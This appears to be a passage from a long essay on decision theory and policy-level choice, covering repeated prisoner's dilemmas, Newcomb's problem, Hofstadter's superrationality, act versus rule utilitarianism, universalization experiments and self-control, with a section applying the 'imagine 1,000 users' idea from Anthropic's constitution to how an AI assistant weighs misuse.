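The first agent sees 100 acts of cooperation and calculates that defecting against all of them would have earned 500. But the opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first defection, so the best possible total is 302, from cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. The second agent has no ordinary regret because defection was the best reply to the moves it saw, nearly all of which were defections it had provoked.

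*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison in a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs divided by five. When both players keep their ordinary regret low, their average behaviour converges to mutual defection. Raman Arora and colleagues had earlier defined policy regret for games by comparing the agent only with someone who repeats a single act. Liu and colleagues compare the agent with policies that can also react to past moves and change over time.

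This standard is harder to meet, and they prove that without restrictions no learner can meet it. In one of their examples, the opponent's first move determines whether it will copy the learner's first move for the rest of the game or do the opposite. The learner should open with cooperation if the opponent will copy it and with defection if the opponent will do the opposite. Either way, the opponent would cooperate from then on. But both players move at the same time, so the learner has to guess. However it guesses, there is some opponent that will defect permanently with probability at least one half. The learner then falls behind by at least 0.5 in every later round, in a game where mutual cooperation is worth 3. Grim trigger causes a similar problem for anyone who learns by trial and error, since defecting once ends cooperation for good.

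Learning becomes possible if old events gradually lose their influence and if the policies used for comparison don't change too quickly. One of Liu and colleagues' proposed learning methods uses an idea from the one-shot deviation principle and evaluates changes to the policy in one round at a time. They tried it in simulations of the stag hunt, in which two players get 1 each for hunting a stag together and 0.5 each for hunting hares, while someone who hunts a stag alone gets 0.1. The learners tended to settle on hunting the stag.

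The guarantee for this method covers only opponents who barely react. In a two-player game, an opponent's probability of choosing an act after one history can be at most 8/7 times its probability after any other history. Tit-for-tat far exceeds this limit, because a single defection takes its probability of cooperation from 1 to 0. Another of their methods can handle a tit-for-tat player who sometimes acts at random, but it requires opponents whose policies change slowly. So these results support policy regret as the right measure against a responsive opponent more firmly than they show how to keep it low.

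### What people do in the laboratory

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. The subjects played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, keeping the same partner within each repeated game. After each round, the game continued with a known probability. The table shows how many subjects cooperated in the first round of a repeated game, depending on the payoffs and the probability of continuing.

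| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation can't be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Experienced subjects were much less likely to cooperate when no threat could sustain it. But even where cooperation was an equilibrium, only about half of them began by cooperating. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was worthwhile even for someone who thought their partner would probably defect. This is a problem for economists who assume players will find the best equilibrium, and it fits the calculation with $x$ above. Subjects also seemed to revise their estimates of $x$, since they were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so.

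Subjects mostly used simple policies. In 15 of the 17 treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report estimates, a majority followed one of three policies: always defect, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) found that cooperation fell as groups grew, even though they kept the minimum discount factor for cooperation constant.

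Subjects might fail to cooperate because they distrust each other or because they misjudge the future. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, ruled out distrust by having people play against a computer program that followed grim trigger. They explained this policy to the subjects, tested their understanding of it, and showed them the program's next move before every choice. With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15 points, cooperation was again the better policy when the probability of continuing was above 0.5. Each subject played 24 repeated games, four at each of six probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7.

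Only 2 of 100 students and 1 of 149 online workers made the best choice every time. The students did take the future into account, since the share who cooperated in the first round rose from 10% when the probability of continuing was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. At 0.4, however, more than half of each group cooperated, although defecting was better. This mistake lost them fairly few points, because permanent cooperation was worth 125 points and permanent defection 140.

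Other mistakes are harder to explain. About half of the subjects in each group cooperated at least once after they had already defected in the same game, even though the program was then certain to defect until the game ended. Many also began by cooperating and later defected, apparently because they were trying to guess which round would be the last. The probability that the game would continue never changed, so if cooperation was worthwhile in the first round, it was just as worthwhile in the fourth. Duffy and colleagues found that this guessing became more common with experience. Their subjects had no equilibrium to select and no reputation to build, so their mistakes show that most of them lacked consistent foresight.

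Games with a known end test backward induction. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* used games with a fixed number of rounds as controls for games of the same expected length that ended at random. People cooperated more when the ending was random. But people don't simply defect from the start when they know the end. Embrey and colleagues analysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. In the games of eight or ten rounds from the earlier experiments, first-round cooperation increased as subjects gained experience.

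Subjects gradually learned to cooperate up to a certain round, as long as their partner did too, and to defect from then on. After that, the first defection came gradually earlier over successive games, as backward induction would suggest. This change was slow, and in simulations of long-run behaviour, some cooperation survived even after much practice. Backward induction therefore predicts the direction of learning fairly well, but it poorly predicts how people will play a ten-round game in the near term.

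### Would repetition settle Newcomb's problem?

Christoph Schmidt-Petri proposes in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005) that an agent should take both boxes if Newcomb's problem arises once, but only Box 2 if it recurs indefinitely, so each side of the dispute is right about a different game. The argument starts from Lewis's claim in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. Suppose each of two prisoners gets $1,000 for betraying the other, and also gets $1 million if the other stays silent. If the two think alike, each one's choice works like a prediction of the other's. Staying silent then corresponds to taking one box, so the results about cooperation in repeated prisoners' dilemmas seem to apply to Newcomb's problem too.

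Whether they do depends on how the predictor makes its later predictions. Suppose it expects the agent to repeat their last choice. Taking both boxes now gains $1,000 but empties Box 2 in the next round, so one-boxing is better for any discount factor above 0.001. Causal decision theory also recommends one-boxing here, since the choice in this round causes the prediction in the next. Schmidt-Petri is right about this case, but the two sides no longer disagree about it.

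Now suppose that the predictor scans the agent once and fills 100 pairs of boxes before the agent opens any of them. The agent faces Newcomb's problem 100 times, but no choice affects any later box. A causal reasoner still takes both boxes every time. If the predictor is accurate, the causal reasoner leaves with $100,000 and a consistent one-boxer leaves with $100 million. The two sides disagree about this case for the same reasons as in the original problem. The causal reasoner's answer changes if the predictor responds to past choices, but not if the problem is merely repeated.

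The effect of a known last round depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor copies the agent's previous choice, a causal reasoner should take one box in each of the first nine rounds of a ten-round game and both boxes in the tenth. If the predictor works out what a causal reasoner will do, it leaves Box 2 empty in the tenth round whatever happened in the ninth. The agent then has no reason to take one box in the ninth round either, and the same argument rules out cooperation in each earlier round, as it does between two players.

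The prisoner's dilemma also resembles Newcomb's problem less closely than the argument needs. Sobel (1991) argues in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that the two match only in versions where the predictor also prefers correctly predicting one box to correctly predicting two. Nozick gave his predictor no such preference. Woodward rejects Lewis's claim altogether in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. Even where the match is exact, the folk theorem shows only that cooperation is one of many possible equilibria, not that an agent should cooperate.

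For the single round, Schmidt-Petri relies on the standard result that players should defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. That result depends on treating the other player's move as fixed while comparing acts. One-boxers deny that an agent should treat an accurate prediction as fixed, so the appeal to game theory gives them no new reason to accept the result.

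## When many agents follow the same rule

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the only connection between the players is that they think alike. They are identical twins, or two copies of one computer program, playing a single round in separate rooms, and each expects the other to make the same choice. The payoffs are the same as in the repeated game: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other.

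Under CDT both twins defect and get 1. Under EDT they cooperate and get 3, because each twin's choice is evidence of the other's. If the other player makes the same choice with probability $p$, cooperating has an expected value of $3p$ and defecting has an expected value of $p + 5(1-p)$, so EDT recommends cooperating only when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. In Newcomb's problem, just over 50.05% was enough because the million was so much larger than the thousand.

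The twins might also share a policy of cooperating with probability $r$, with each of them randomising separately. Its ex ante value to each twin is

$$V(r) = 3r^2 + 5r(1-r) + (1-r)^2 = 1 + 3r - r^2,$$

which is highest at $r = 1$. If a lone defector got 10 instead of 5, the value would be $1 + 8r - 6r^2$. The best policy would then be to cooperate two thirds of the time, which is worth about 3.67 to each twin. Nobody would find this policy by asking which single act both twins should perform.

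The connection between the players can sometimes be made causal. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, mentions a variant in which two computer programs read each other before they play. Suppose one program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Submitting a copy against it earns 3, and submitting anything else earns at most 1, because the program then defects. CDT and EDT agree about which program to submit, since the submission affects what the opponent does.

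### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) extended the argument about twins to strangers who share only their rationality. He compared them to two schoolchildren in different states who each divide 507 by 13. If both do the sum correctly, both get 39, though neither has influenced the other. If reason also settles what to do in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, then all rational players will make the same choice. Each prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, so each should cooperate, even if the other players have already sealed their answers in envelopes. Hofstadter called people who reason this way, and count on each other to do so, superrational.

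He tested the idea in 1983 by writing to twenty friends. Each sent back one choice, which counted as their move against each of the other nineteen, with the payoffs above in dollars. Universal cooperation would have paid $57 each and universal defection $19. Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Even some of the six cooperated for other reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to name him as a defector.

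These friends would have needed to be quite similar for cooperation to make sense on evidential grounds. Suppose that some of the other nineteen are certain to make the same choice as a given player, and that the rest cooperate 30% of the time, as the whole group did. If eight are certain to match, the player can expect $33.90 from cooperating and $32.20 from defecting. If only seven are, the player can expect $31.80 from cooperating and $33.40 from defecting.

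Hofstadter's argument has a gap even if all the players are perfectly rational. A causal reasoner can agree that they will all reach the same answer, and add that the answer is to defect. To rule this out, Hofstadter compares a world in which reason recommends cooperation with one in which it recommends defection. But if reasoning is like arithmetic, at most one of these worlds is possible, just as 507 divided by 13 can't be 49. Functional decision theory has the same difficulty, because it involves supposing that a procedure returns an output it doesn't return. Hofstadter acknowledged that the word "choice" is misleading here, but he didn't develop a full theory. LessWrong summarises the principle behind his examples: in symmetric games, one should reason as if one controlled the other player's policy.

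Another of his examples shows how demanding that principle can be. A trillionaire will give $1 billion to one of twenty people, but only if that person alone sends a telegram asking for it. If all twenty think alike and simply decide whether to send a telegram, either everybody sends one or nobody does, and nobody wins. The best shared policy is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number comes up. The chance that exactly one person sends a telegram is then 38%, so the policy is worth about $19 million to each player on average.

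Nineteen times out of twenty, a player who follows the die must do nothing. They can then win only by breaking the policy, so they may be tempted to send a telegram anyway. Hofstadter replies that someone who would do this never really decided to abide by the die. If all the players reasoned their way out of a bad roll, all twenty would send telegrams. Omega's coin toss involves the same conflict between planning and acting, but here each player also needs the others to resist the temptation.

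### What each kind of utilitarian takes as given

The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier for people who care about everyone equally than for selfish people. With the payoffs above, the two players' total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Someone who wants the highest total will therefore cooperate whatever the other player does, without needing a theory about twins. A society of such people might seem to have no use for choosing by policies.

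The economist John Harsanyi defined act and rule utilitarianism in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985). Under act utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the highest expected social utility in the existing situation. Under rule utilitarianism, the right act is the one that follows the correct moral rule, which is the rule that would produce the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in all similar situations.

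Harsanyi treats both as problems of maximising the same quantity under different constraints. Let $W$ be expected social utility, let $s_i$ be the policy of utilitarian $i$, and let $s_{-i}$ stand for the policies of all the other utilitarians. Then

$$\text{act utilitarian: } \max_{s_i} W(s_i, s_{-i}), \qquad \text{rule utilitarian: } \max_{s} W(s, s, \dots, s).$$

The act utilitarian takes the other agents' strategies, $s_{-i}$, as given, while the rule utilitarian assumes that all utilitarians will use the same policy. The causal reasoner and the superrational player differ in the same way, except that they are selfish. Rule utilitarianism holds that a moral person should evaluate rules as though all moral people were choosing together, even if no one's choice affects anyone else's.

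The philosophers Richard Brandt and David Lyons tried to show that act and rule utilitarianism are equivalent. The usual argument is that whenever breaking a rule would do more good, a better rule would include an exception for that case. Once the rule contains every worthwhile exception, it requires the same acts as act utilitarianism. The argument works for the walker in the Lake District, who can improve the rule for one forecast without affecting what happens after another. In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, Harsanyi (1977) concludes that it fails for moral rules in general, because of what he calls the expectation effect, the incentive effect and the coordination effect.

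### Why an exception can spoil a promise

Harsanyi used promises to illustrate the expectation and incentive effects, and an example with invented numbers shows how they work. A farmer needs a neighbour's help with today's harvest. The farmer would gain 20 from the help, and the neighbour would lose 9 by giving it. In return, the farmer promises a day's work next week, which is worth 10 to the neighbour. The farmer usually loses 4 by keeping the promise, but one time in five something goes wrong at home and the loss is 15.

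On a bad day, keeping the promise leaves the farmer 15 worse off and the neighbour only 10 better off, so breaking it improves the total by 5. If the neighbour helped either way, a rule of keeping promises "unless breaking them does more good" would therefore raise the value of the whole arrangement from 14.8 under the strict rule to 15.8.

But under the rule with the exception, the neighbour can expect the farmer to turn up only 80% of the time. This change in what people can count on is the expectation effect. The promise is now worth 8 to the neighbour, less than the 9 they give up by helping, so a self-interested neighbour stays at home. This change in what people have reason to do is the incentive effect. The arrangement is now worth 0 instead of 14.8, even though the exception improves every case in which the farmer uses it.

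An act utilitarian farmer would count the damage a broken promise does to future trust. But suppose the neighbour is about to move abroad and nobody else will ever hear about it. On a bad day, breaking the promise would still do more good than keeping it, and a neighbour who knows how the farmer thinks can foresee this. The farmer is then in much the same position as the hitchhiker at the cash machine, except that the farmer's motive isn't selfish.

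Philosophers disagree about how far this problem would spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* lists D. H. Hodgson and Harsanyi among those who think trust would break down if everyone decided each case by calculating the overall good, and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who think it wouldn't. The optimists' view has some merit. A neighbour who relies on a promise loses more if the farmer breaks it, which gives an act utilitarian more reason to keep it. And a neighbour who was also a utilitarian would help with the harvest for nothing, because 20 is more than 9. The loss in the example depends on the neighbour being partly self-interested, as most people are.

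### A vote that needs everybody

The coordination effect doesn't depend on changing what anyone else expects or wants. Harsanyi argued that it defeats the equivalence thesis even if one ignores the other two effects. In one of his examples, 1,000 voters all favour a very desirable measure that will pass only if they all vote. Voting is slightly inconvenient, and they can't communicate. Rule utilitarians would all vote. Harsanyi thought act utilitarians would vote only if they were reasonably sure that the other 999 would, so a single doubter could defeat the measure.

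In *Consequentialism and voting*, Schwarz checks this by supposing that the measure is worth 2,000 units to the group and that each vote subtracts 1. The table gives the group's total.

| | All 999 others vote | Only 998 others vote |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 1,000 | −999 |
| Stay at home | −999 | −998 |

A vote gains 1,999 if everyone else votes and loses 1 otherwise. If $q$ is the probability that all the others vote, voting is better when $1{,}999q > 1 - q$, or $q > 1/2{,}000$. That probability is far lower than "reasonably sure" suggests. Schwarz suspects that people go wrong because they consider only the most likely outcome, in which their vote makes no difference, instead of the average over all outcomes.

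The correction is right, but a 1 in 2,000 chance of a full turnout is harder to reach than it sounds. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 99.24% likely to vote. So an act utilitarian should vote if she expects seven absentees, but not if she expects eight. The condition is much easier to meet if the voters resemble each other, because a 1% chance that they all think alike and will all vote is twenty times what is needed.

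The size of the group matters a lot. In a smaller game in Hofstadter's book, devised by the mathematician Bob Wolf, twenty people each have a button. Pressing it pays $100, but if nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000. Hofstadter worried that the slightest doubt would grow as the players imagined each other's doubts, until they all pressed. But if each of the others is 99% likely to hold back, there is an 83% chance that all nineteen will, and holding back is worth about $826 on average. If 999 other voters are each 99% likely to vote, the chance that they all do is less than 1 in 20,000.

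Schwarz also points out that it is a bad idea to rely on absolute unanimity if illness or forgetfulness may keep people away. If there is less than an even chance that everyone who intends to vote will manage it, the group does better with a rule of staying at home. Extending his numbers gives an awkward result for act utilitarians, who can get stuck voting when the best rule would be to stay at home. Suppose everyone intends to vote, but there is only a 10% chance that all of the other 999 will get there. Each voter who does get there adds an expected 199 to the total by voting, because the others' efforts are already fixed, but the group loses about 800 on average.

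Arif Ahmed, replying to Schwarz, asked what would happen if everyone did the calculation and knew that everyone else had done it too. Universal voting is an equilibrium, and so is universal abstention, since one vote is useless if nobody else votes. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone votes with the same probability,

$$p^* = \left(\frac{1}{2{,}000}\right)^{1/999} \approx 0.9924.$$

About 992 people then vote, and the measure passes roughly once in 2,000 elections. The group loses about 991 on average, which is worse than if everyone had voted or nobody had. Ahmed adds that a more valuable measure lowers $p^*$, so fewer people vote for it.

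This equilibrium is probably not much of a danger in practice. If voters expect turnout to be slightly above 99.24%, they should all vote, and if they expect it to be slightly below, they should all stay at home. Universal abstention is a greater danger, because one person's vote can't get the measure passed when everyone else abstains. Schwarz is tempted to say that ideally rational people must aim for the best equilibrium, but he concedes that standard decision theory doesn't require this. Without that requirement, act utilitarianism permits the voters to get the measure passed but doesn't ensure that they will. Harsanyi was therefore right that the theories differ, although he overstated how confident an act utilitarian has to be.

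### When only some people will take part

The lawyer and philosopher Donald Regan thought that writers on act utilitarianism often confused two questions: whether everyone's following the theory guarantees the best result for the group, and whether it is compatible with that result. The unanimous vote shows that it doesn't guarantee the best result. Compatibility is easier to establish, because if a group's acts already produce the best possible total, no single person can improve on it by acting differently.

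Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, argues that utilitarians have two equally compelling aims. Each person should do the most good they can in their circumstances, and so should each group. He claims to prove that no traditional form of utilitarianism achieves both. Under his alternative, co-operative utilitarianism, an agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences. The agent then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group will behave.

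Suppose the measure needs only 800 of the 1,000 votes, and some people will stay at home whatever happens. The costs and benefits are the same as before. The table shows the group's total under three ways of deciding.

| | 150 people refuse to vote | 250 people refuse to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else votes | 1,150 | −750 |
| Act utilitarians in equilibrium | 1,200 or 0 | 0 |
| Regan's cooperators | 1,200 | 0 |

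A rule that tells everyone to vote wastes 50 votes in one case and 750 in the other. Act utilitarians avoid that waste, but when 850 people are willing to vote, each might stay at home because they expect the others to. (The table leaves out equilibria in which people randomise.) Regan's cooperators choose 800 people to vote if there are enough of them, and otherwise all stay at home. Harsanyi's theory also takes account of people who aren't morally motivated, so the crudest rule in the table isn't his. But his utilitarians must all follow the same policy, so they would need a rule such as drawing lots to keep exactly 50 of them at home.

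The economist Roy Harrod had earlier made a suggestion similar to Regan's. He proposed that before following a practice that isn't general, people should ask whether it would do enough good if only the conscientious took part. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed this as either circular or self-contradictory. His objection is understandable, since whether I belong to the group seems to depend on whether I cooperate with its members, and their membership depends on whether they cooperate with me. Regan spends two difficult chapters arguing that the idea is logically sound. He admits that his theory still has a defect, but claims that no possible theory does better.

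In practice, the harder problem is finding out who is willing to cooperate, as it was for Gauthier's constrained maximisers. Regan says his main interest is theoretical, and that the rival forms of utilitarianism, as their best-known defenders present them, tend to converge in practice.

Sometimes it is enough to know roughly how many people will take part. In Hofstadter's game with a very large number of players, suppose that a fraction $\rho$ would all cooperate or all defect together, and that everyone else defects. Cooperating earns each member of the group about $3\rho$ per opponent and defecting earns them 1, so they gain by cooperating if they make up more than a third of the players. If they make up half the players, cooperating earns them about 1.5 per opponent, while the defectors earn about 3.

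Hammond considers cases where the best turnout is less than full, as he thinks it usually is in elections. Suppose that 60% would be ideal, that half the population will follow a moral rule, and that the other half votes 40% of the time. The followers should then vote 80% of the time to bring the average to 60%. If the other half voted 60% of the time, the followers should do the same. In neither case would it help if the followers always voted on the grounds that it would be bad if nobody did.

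### Do people ask "what if everyone did that?"

People who feel obliged to vote or recycle often ask what would happen if nobody did. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this question affects moral judgments or only provides a convenient explanation afterwards. The researchers first had to make the question more precise, because the world would be in trouble if everyone became a dentist, but this doesn't make dentistry wrong. They therefore asked what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do something, which depends on how many people want to do it.

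Let $U(n)$ be the group's utility if $n$ people perform an act, and let $n_i$ be the number who would like to. In their model, the probability that someone judges the act acceptable is

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau\,(U(0) - U(n_i)) + \beta}},$$

where $\tau$ measures how much the consequences matter to the judgment and $\beta$ is a general leaning towards accepting or condemning. An act utilitarian would instead compare the number of people who will *actually* perform the act with that number plus one.

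In the main experiment, participants read about John, one of 20 people on holiday who fish in a lake (or, in other versions, gather mushrooms or clams, or hunt birds or rabbits). A new hook catches many more fish. It does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. Some participants were told that the other 19 weren't interested in it. The rest were told that all 19 would have liked to use it but had decided not to because they were worried about the fish.

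John's hook would do no damage in either version, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use it when the others weren't interested, and only 44% did when they were (the analysis covered 608 people). In a follow-up with 250 people, everybody else was interested but preferred traditional fishing. Here, 51% found John's use acceptable if widespread use would kill the fish, and 93% did if it wouldn't, so participants weren't simply copying the behaviour of John's neighbours.

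Whether John himself would suffer also made little difference. In another version he ran a tour boat, and a new engine oil would raise his profits but kill the fish if everyone used it. Acceptance still fell from 71% to 42% when the others were interested in the oil too. Participants seemed to care about what would happen to everyone who used the lake.

These results don't show that most people reason this way. When Levine and colleagues asked each participant about several different numbers of interested people, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% always condemned it. Only the remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly where universal permission would become harmful. The experimenters also excluded half of that study's recruits for failing control questions. Among 180 children aged 4 to 11 who judged two similar stories, 79% gave the same answer to both. Of the rest, 26 changed in the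 predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

The lake case is useful because it removes the other reasons for thinking about policies. The neighbours have already decided, so John cannot influence them by his choice or learn anything new about them from it. Regan's approach might even favour letting somebody use the hook, since the lake can support two. Drawing lots for two hooks would produce more fish than a complete ban, without harming the lake. People who condemn John may therefore be objecting that he takes a privilege the others have given up. When Levine and colleagues asked a separate group why using the hook was wrong, 86% accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a good explanation, but 56% also accepted that it was unfair.

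### One answer to everyone who asks

Unlike John, who can tell himself apart from the other people at the lake, an AI system that receives the same message from many people often can't tell them apart, so it applies the same rule to all of them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, says that because so many people with different intentions write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". The document suggests imagining that 1,000 users had sent the same message and asking which response would be best for all of them.

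One of its examples is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, and the information is easy to find. A request for detailed instructions on making such a gas calls for more caution. According to Anthropic, some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one user in a million would misuse them, while others are fine even if most users mean harm.

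To see how all of these can be true, suppose that an answer is worth 1 unit to each user with a legitimate purpose.

| Request | Misusers per 1,000 | Added harm per misuser | Total value of answering all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chemicals not to mix | 10 | 5 | 990 − 50 = 940 |
| Detailed instructions for a gas | 10 | 500 | 990 − 5,000 = −4,010 |
| A request that most users make for bad reasons, but with little power to harm | 600 | 0.1 | 400 − 60 = 340 |
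| Help with something that could kill many people | 0.001 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000 |

The typical sender of the second message is harmless, and so is nearly every sender of the fourth. An assistant that considered only the most likely sender would answer both, making the same mistake that Schwarz found in reasoning about elections.

In this simple form, though, the exercise doesn't conflict with act-by-act maximisation. Dividing each total by 1,000 gives the expected value of a single answer, which has the same sign. The message is an observation, like the walker's weather forecast, and who sent it is the unknown state of the world. Imagining 1,000 users is a good way to estimate the probabilities, but an assistant that already knew them would choose the same response for one user as for all 1,000.

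The two approaches can favour different answers when the effects of each answer depend on the others. A person who nudges a friend towards their own opinion has little effect on society, but Anthropic warns that Claude could make people's views more alike by doing the same in a very large number of conversations. Similarly, Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude is in an "unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the later ones. This resembles Harsanyi's expectation effect, since people who know that an assistant tells kind lies have less reason to believe its truthful reassurances.

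The incentive effect matters too, because people can change what they write. Suppose that 1,000 users ask for the detailed instructions and say they teach chemistry, but one of them is lying and would do 500 units of harm. Answering them all is worth 999 − 500 = 499, so trusting such claims looks like a good rule. If would-be misusers learn of the rule and the number of liars among the 1,000 rises to five, answering them all is worth 995 − 2,500 = −1,505. An assistant that looks ahead could consider what people learn from its earlier answers. But if its developer publishes the rule, as Anthropic publishes its constitution, misusers can adapt before the assistant has answered anyone.

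## How one person's choices add up over time

Small choices can also add up within a single life. One late evening at the office does little harm to a marriage, and one skipped run does little to anyone's health, but a few hundred of either can do a lot of harm. In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) discuss "distributed choices" of this kind, such as how often people exercise, how much they save and how they spend their free time. People decide about one evening or one purchase at a time and rarely decide on the total. Herrnstein and Prelec argue that the total can be reliably worse than it should be, even by the person's own standards.

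### Taking whatever pays more now

Melioration means choosing whichever option currently pays more and ignoring how the choice changes later payoffs. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between working late (A) and going home (B), and let $x$ be the share of A among their last ten choices. A pays $6-4x$ and B pays $4-4x$, so A always pays 2 more. But someone who keeps choosing A a share $x$ of the time gets an average of

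$$x(6-4x) + (1-x)(4-4x) = 4 - 2x.$$

Always working late therefore yields 2 per evening, and always going home yields 4. Each late evening makes both options worse, but working late still looks better every time.

Someone who looks ahead can get this right one choice at a time. Choosing A brings an extra 2 now but lowers each of the next ten payoffs by 0.4, a total loss of 4, so B is better by 2. A is better only in the last five choices, when too few payoffs remain for the loss to exceed the gain. A very impatient person might also prefer A throughout, but only if their discount factor per choice were below about 0.87. So melioration differs from act-by-act maximisation, which does count later effects.

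*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes a 1986 experiment with the same structure. For ten minutes, 17 people earned two cents each time they pressed one of two keys. After each press they had to wait, always two seconds less for the quick key than for the slow one. But the more often they had pressed the quick key in their last ten choices, the longer they waited after either key. Pressing only the quick key earned 67% as much as pressing only the slow one. Nobody found the best policy, and all but one person pressed the quick key more often than the slow one. More than 40% pressed the quick key at least nine times out of ten.

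These people may have missed the delayed effect, or they may have noticed it but been too impatient to act on it. The later experiments by Herrnstein and colleagues mostly support the first explanation. When the waiting time depended on the last three choices instead of the last ten, the share of quick choices fell from 85% to 46%. People also did much better when their choices changed each coin's value, which was shown on the screen, instead of the waiting time.

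Telling people what each option would do helped less than one might expect. In another version, twelve people without a hint made the quick choice 86% of the time towards the end of the session. Another twelve were told in their instructions which option would speed up both payoffs and which would slow them down. They still made the quick choice 40% of the time, and only three came close to the best policy. Some of those who ignored the advice said they didn't believe it, or that their own results had made them doubt it.

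They may have been wrong to doubt it, but experience in these games can be misleading. In *Melioration as Rational Choice* (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013), twelve students made 800 choices each. Each choice gave them a chance of winning two cents, with a probability equal to the payoff in the example above divided by six. Always choosing B would have earned $10.67 on average, and always choosing A $5.33. The students chose B 46% of the time and earned an average of $7.72.

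Sims and colleagues then calculated what an ideal learner would have concluded from each student's own choices and winnings. Such a learner doesn't know how many past choices matter, or that their order is irrelevant, and ten choices between two options can form 1,024 different sequences. Halfway through the experiment, about half of the students had seen evidence that would have led this learner to expect higher winnings from always choosing A. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people find delayed effects hard to detect than that people can't resist a quick reward. They also suggest that customs such as three meals a day or a fixed working day are useful because people can follow them without having worked out the delayed effects. Herrnstein and colleagues think these customs exist partly to correct people's failure to take such effects into account.

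Quinn's eater enjoys each bite but also cares about their looks, and no single bite makes a visible difference. The eater can still weigh each bite's pleasure against its average harm. If a thousand extra bites do 500 units of harm, each does half a unit on average, so a bite that brings 0.3 units of pleasure isn't worth taking. This holds even if the harm comes in jumps and the eater has no idea which bite will cause one. The puzzle remains only if the eater, when it comes to looks, cares just about visible differences, so that each bite is better than stopping but a thousand bites are worse than none. No utility scale can represent those preferences, and an eater who has them needs to decide in advance where to stop.

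### Treating tonight's choice as a precedent

People often give in to temptation even when they understand the later effects. Herrnstein, in *Rational Choice Theory*, reports asking people to choose between $100 tomorrow and $115 a week later. A fair number took the $100. When he offered $100 in 52 weeks or $115 in 53, most of these people switched to the $115. Herrnstein based this on informal observation, but the pattern is familiar from everyday life, as when people plan to start a diet next week.

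A constant discount rate can't explain the switch. It also has absurd implications, since someone who always discounted by more than 15% a week would prefer $100 tomorrow to $140,000 a year later. Herrnstein and the psychiatrist George Ainslie instead propose that people discount hyperbolically, which means that the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that. In a simple version, a reward of size $R$ that is $D$ days away has a present value of

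$$\frac{R}{1+D}.$$

Suppose a drink tonight and a clear head tomorrow are worth 6 and 10 when they come. Tonight, the clear head is still a day away and is worth only 5 to the person, so they drink. A week earlier, the drink was worth 0.75 and the clear head 1.11, so they planned not to drink. Ulysses needed his crew to deal with a similar change of preference. Ainslie proposes that people can manage without a crew if they see tonight's choice as a precedent for later ones, and so compare whole series of rewards. If the person makes the same choice every evening, the values add up as follows.

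| Evenings considered together | Drink every time | Abstain every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 11 | 10.83 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 12.83 |

When the person considers four evenings together, abstaining is better, even though drinking is better for tonight alone. Bundling the evenings works because the person already prefers a clear head on the later ones. It wouldn't change the choice of someone with a constant discount rate. For them, each later evening is a scaled-down copy of tonight, so whichever option is better tonight is better for any number of evenings.

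A person can choose differently tomorrow, but Ainslie argues in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that tonight's choice affects later ones through self-prediction. People judge what they will do later partly by what they do now, so someone who drinks tonight has less reason to believe that they will abstain tomorrow. If that belief was what made abstaining seem worthwhile, a single lapse can end their abstinence, much as one defection ends cooperation between two grim-trigger players.

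The connection between tonight's choice and later ones has to be fairly strong. The drinker loses 1 by abstaining tonight and, valued from tonight, would gain 1.33 by also abstaining on the next three evenings. For that gain to justify abstaining tonight, doing so must raise the chance of abstaining on those evenings by at least 75 percentage points. If tonight's choice affects the next six evenings, the gain is 2.62 and an increase of 38 points is enough.

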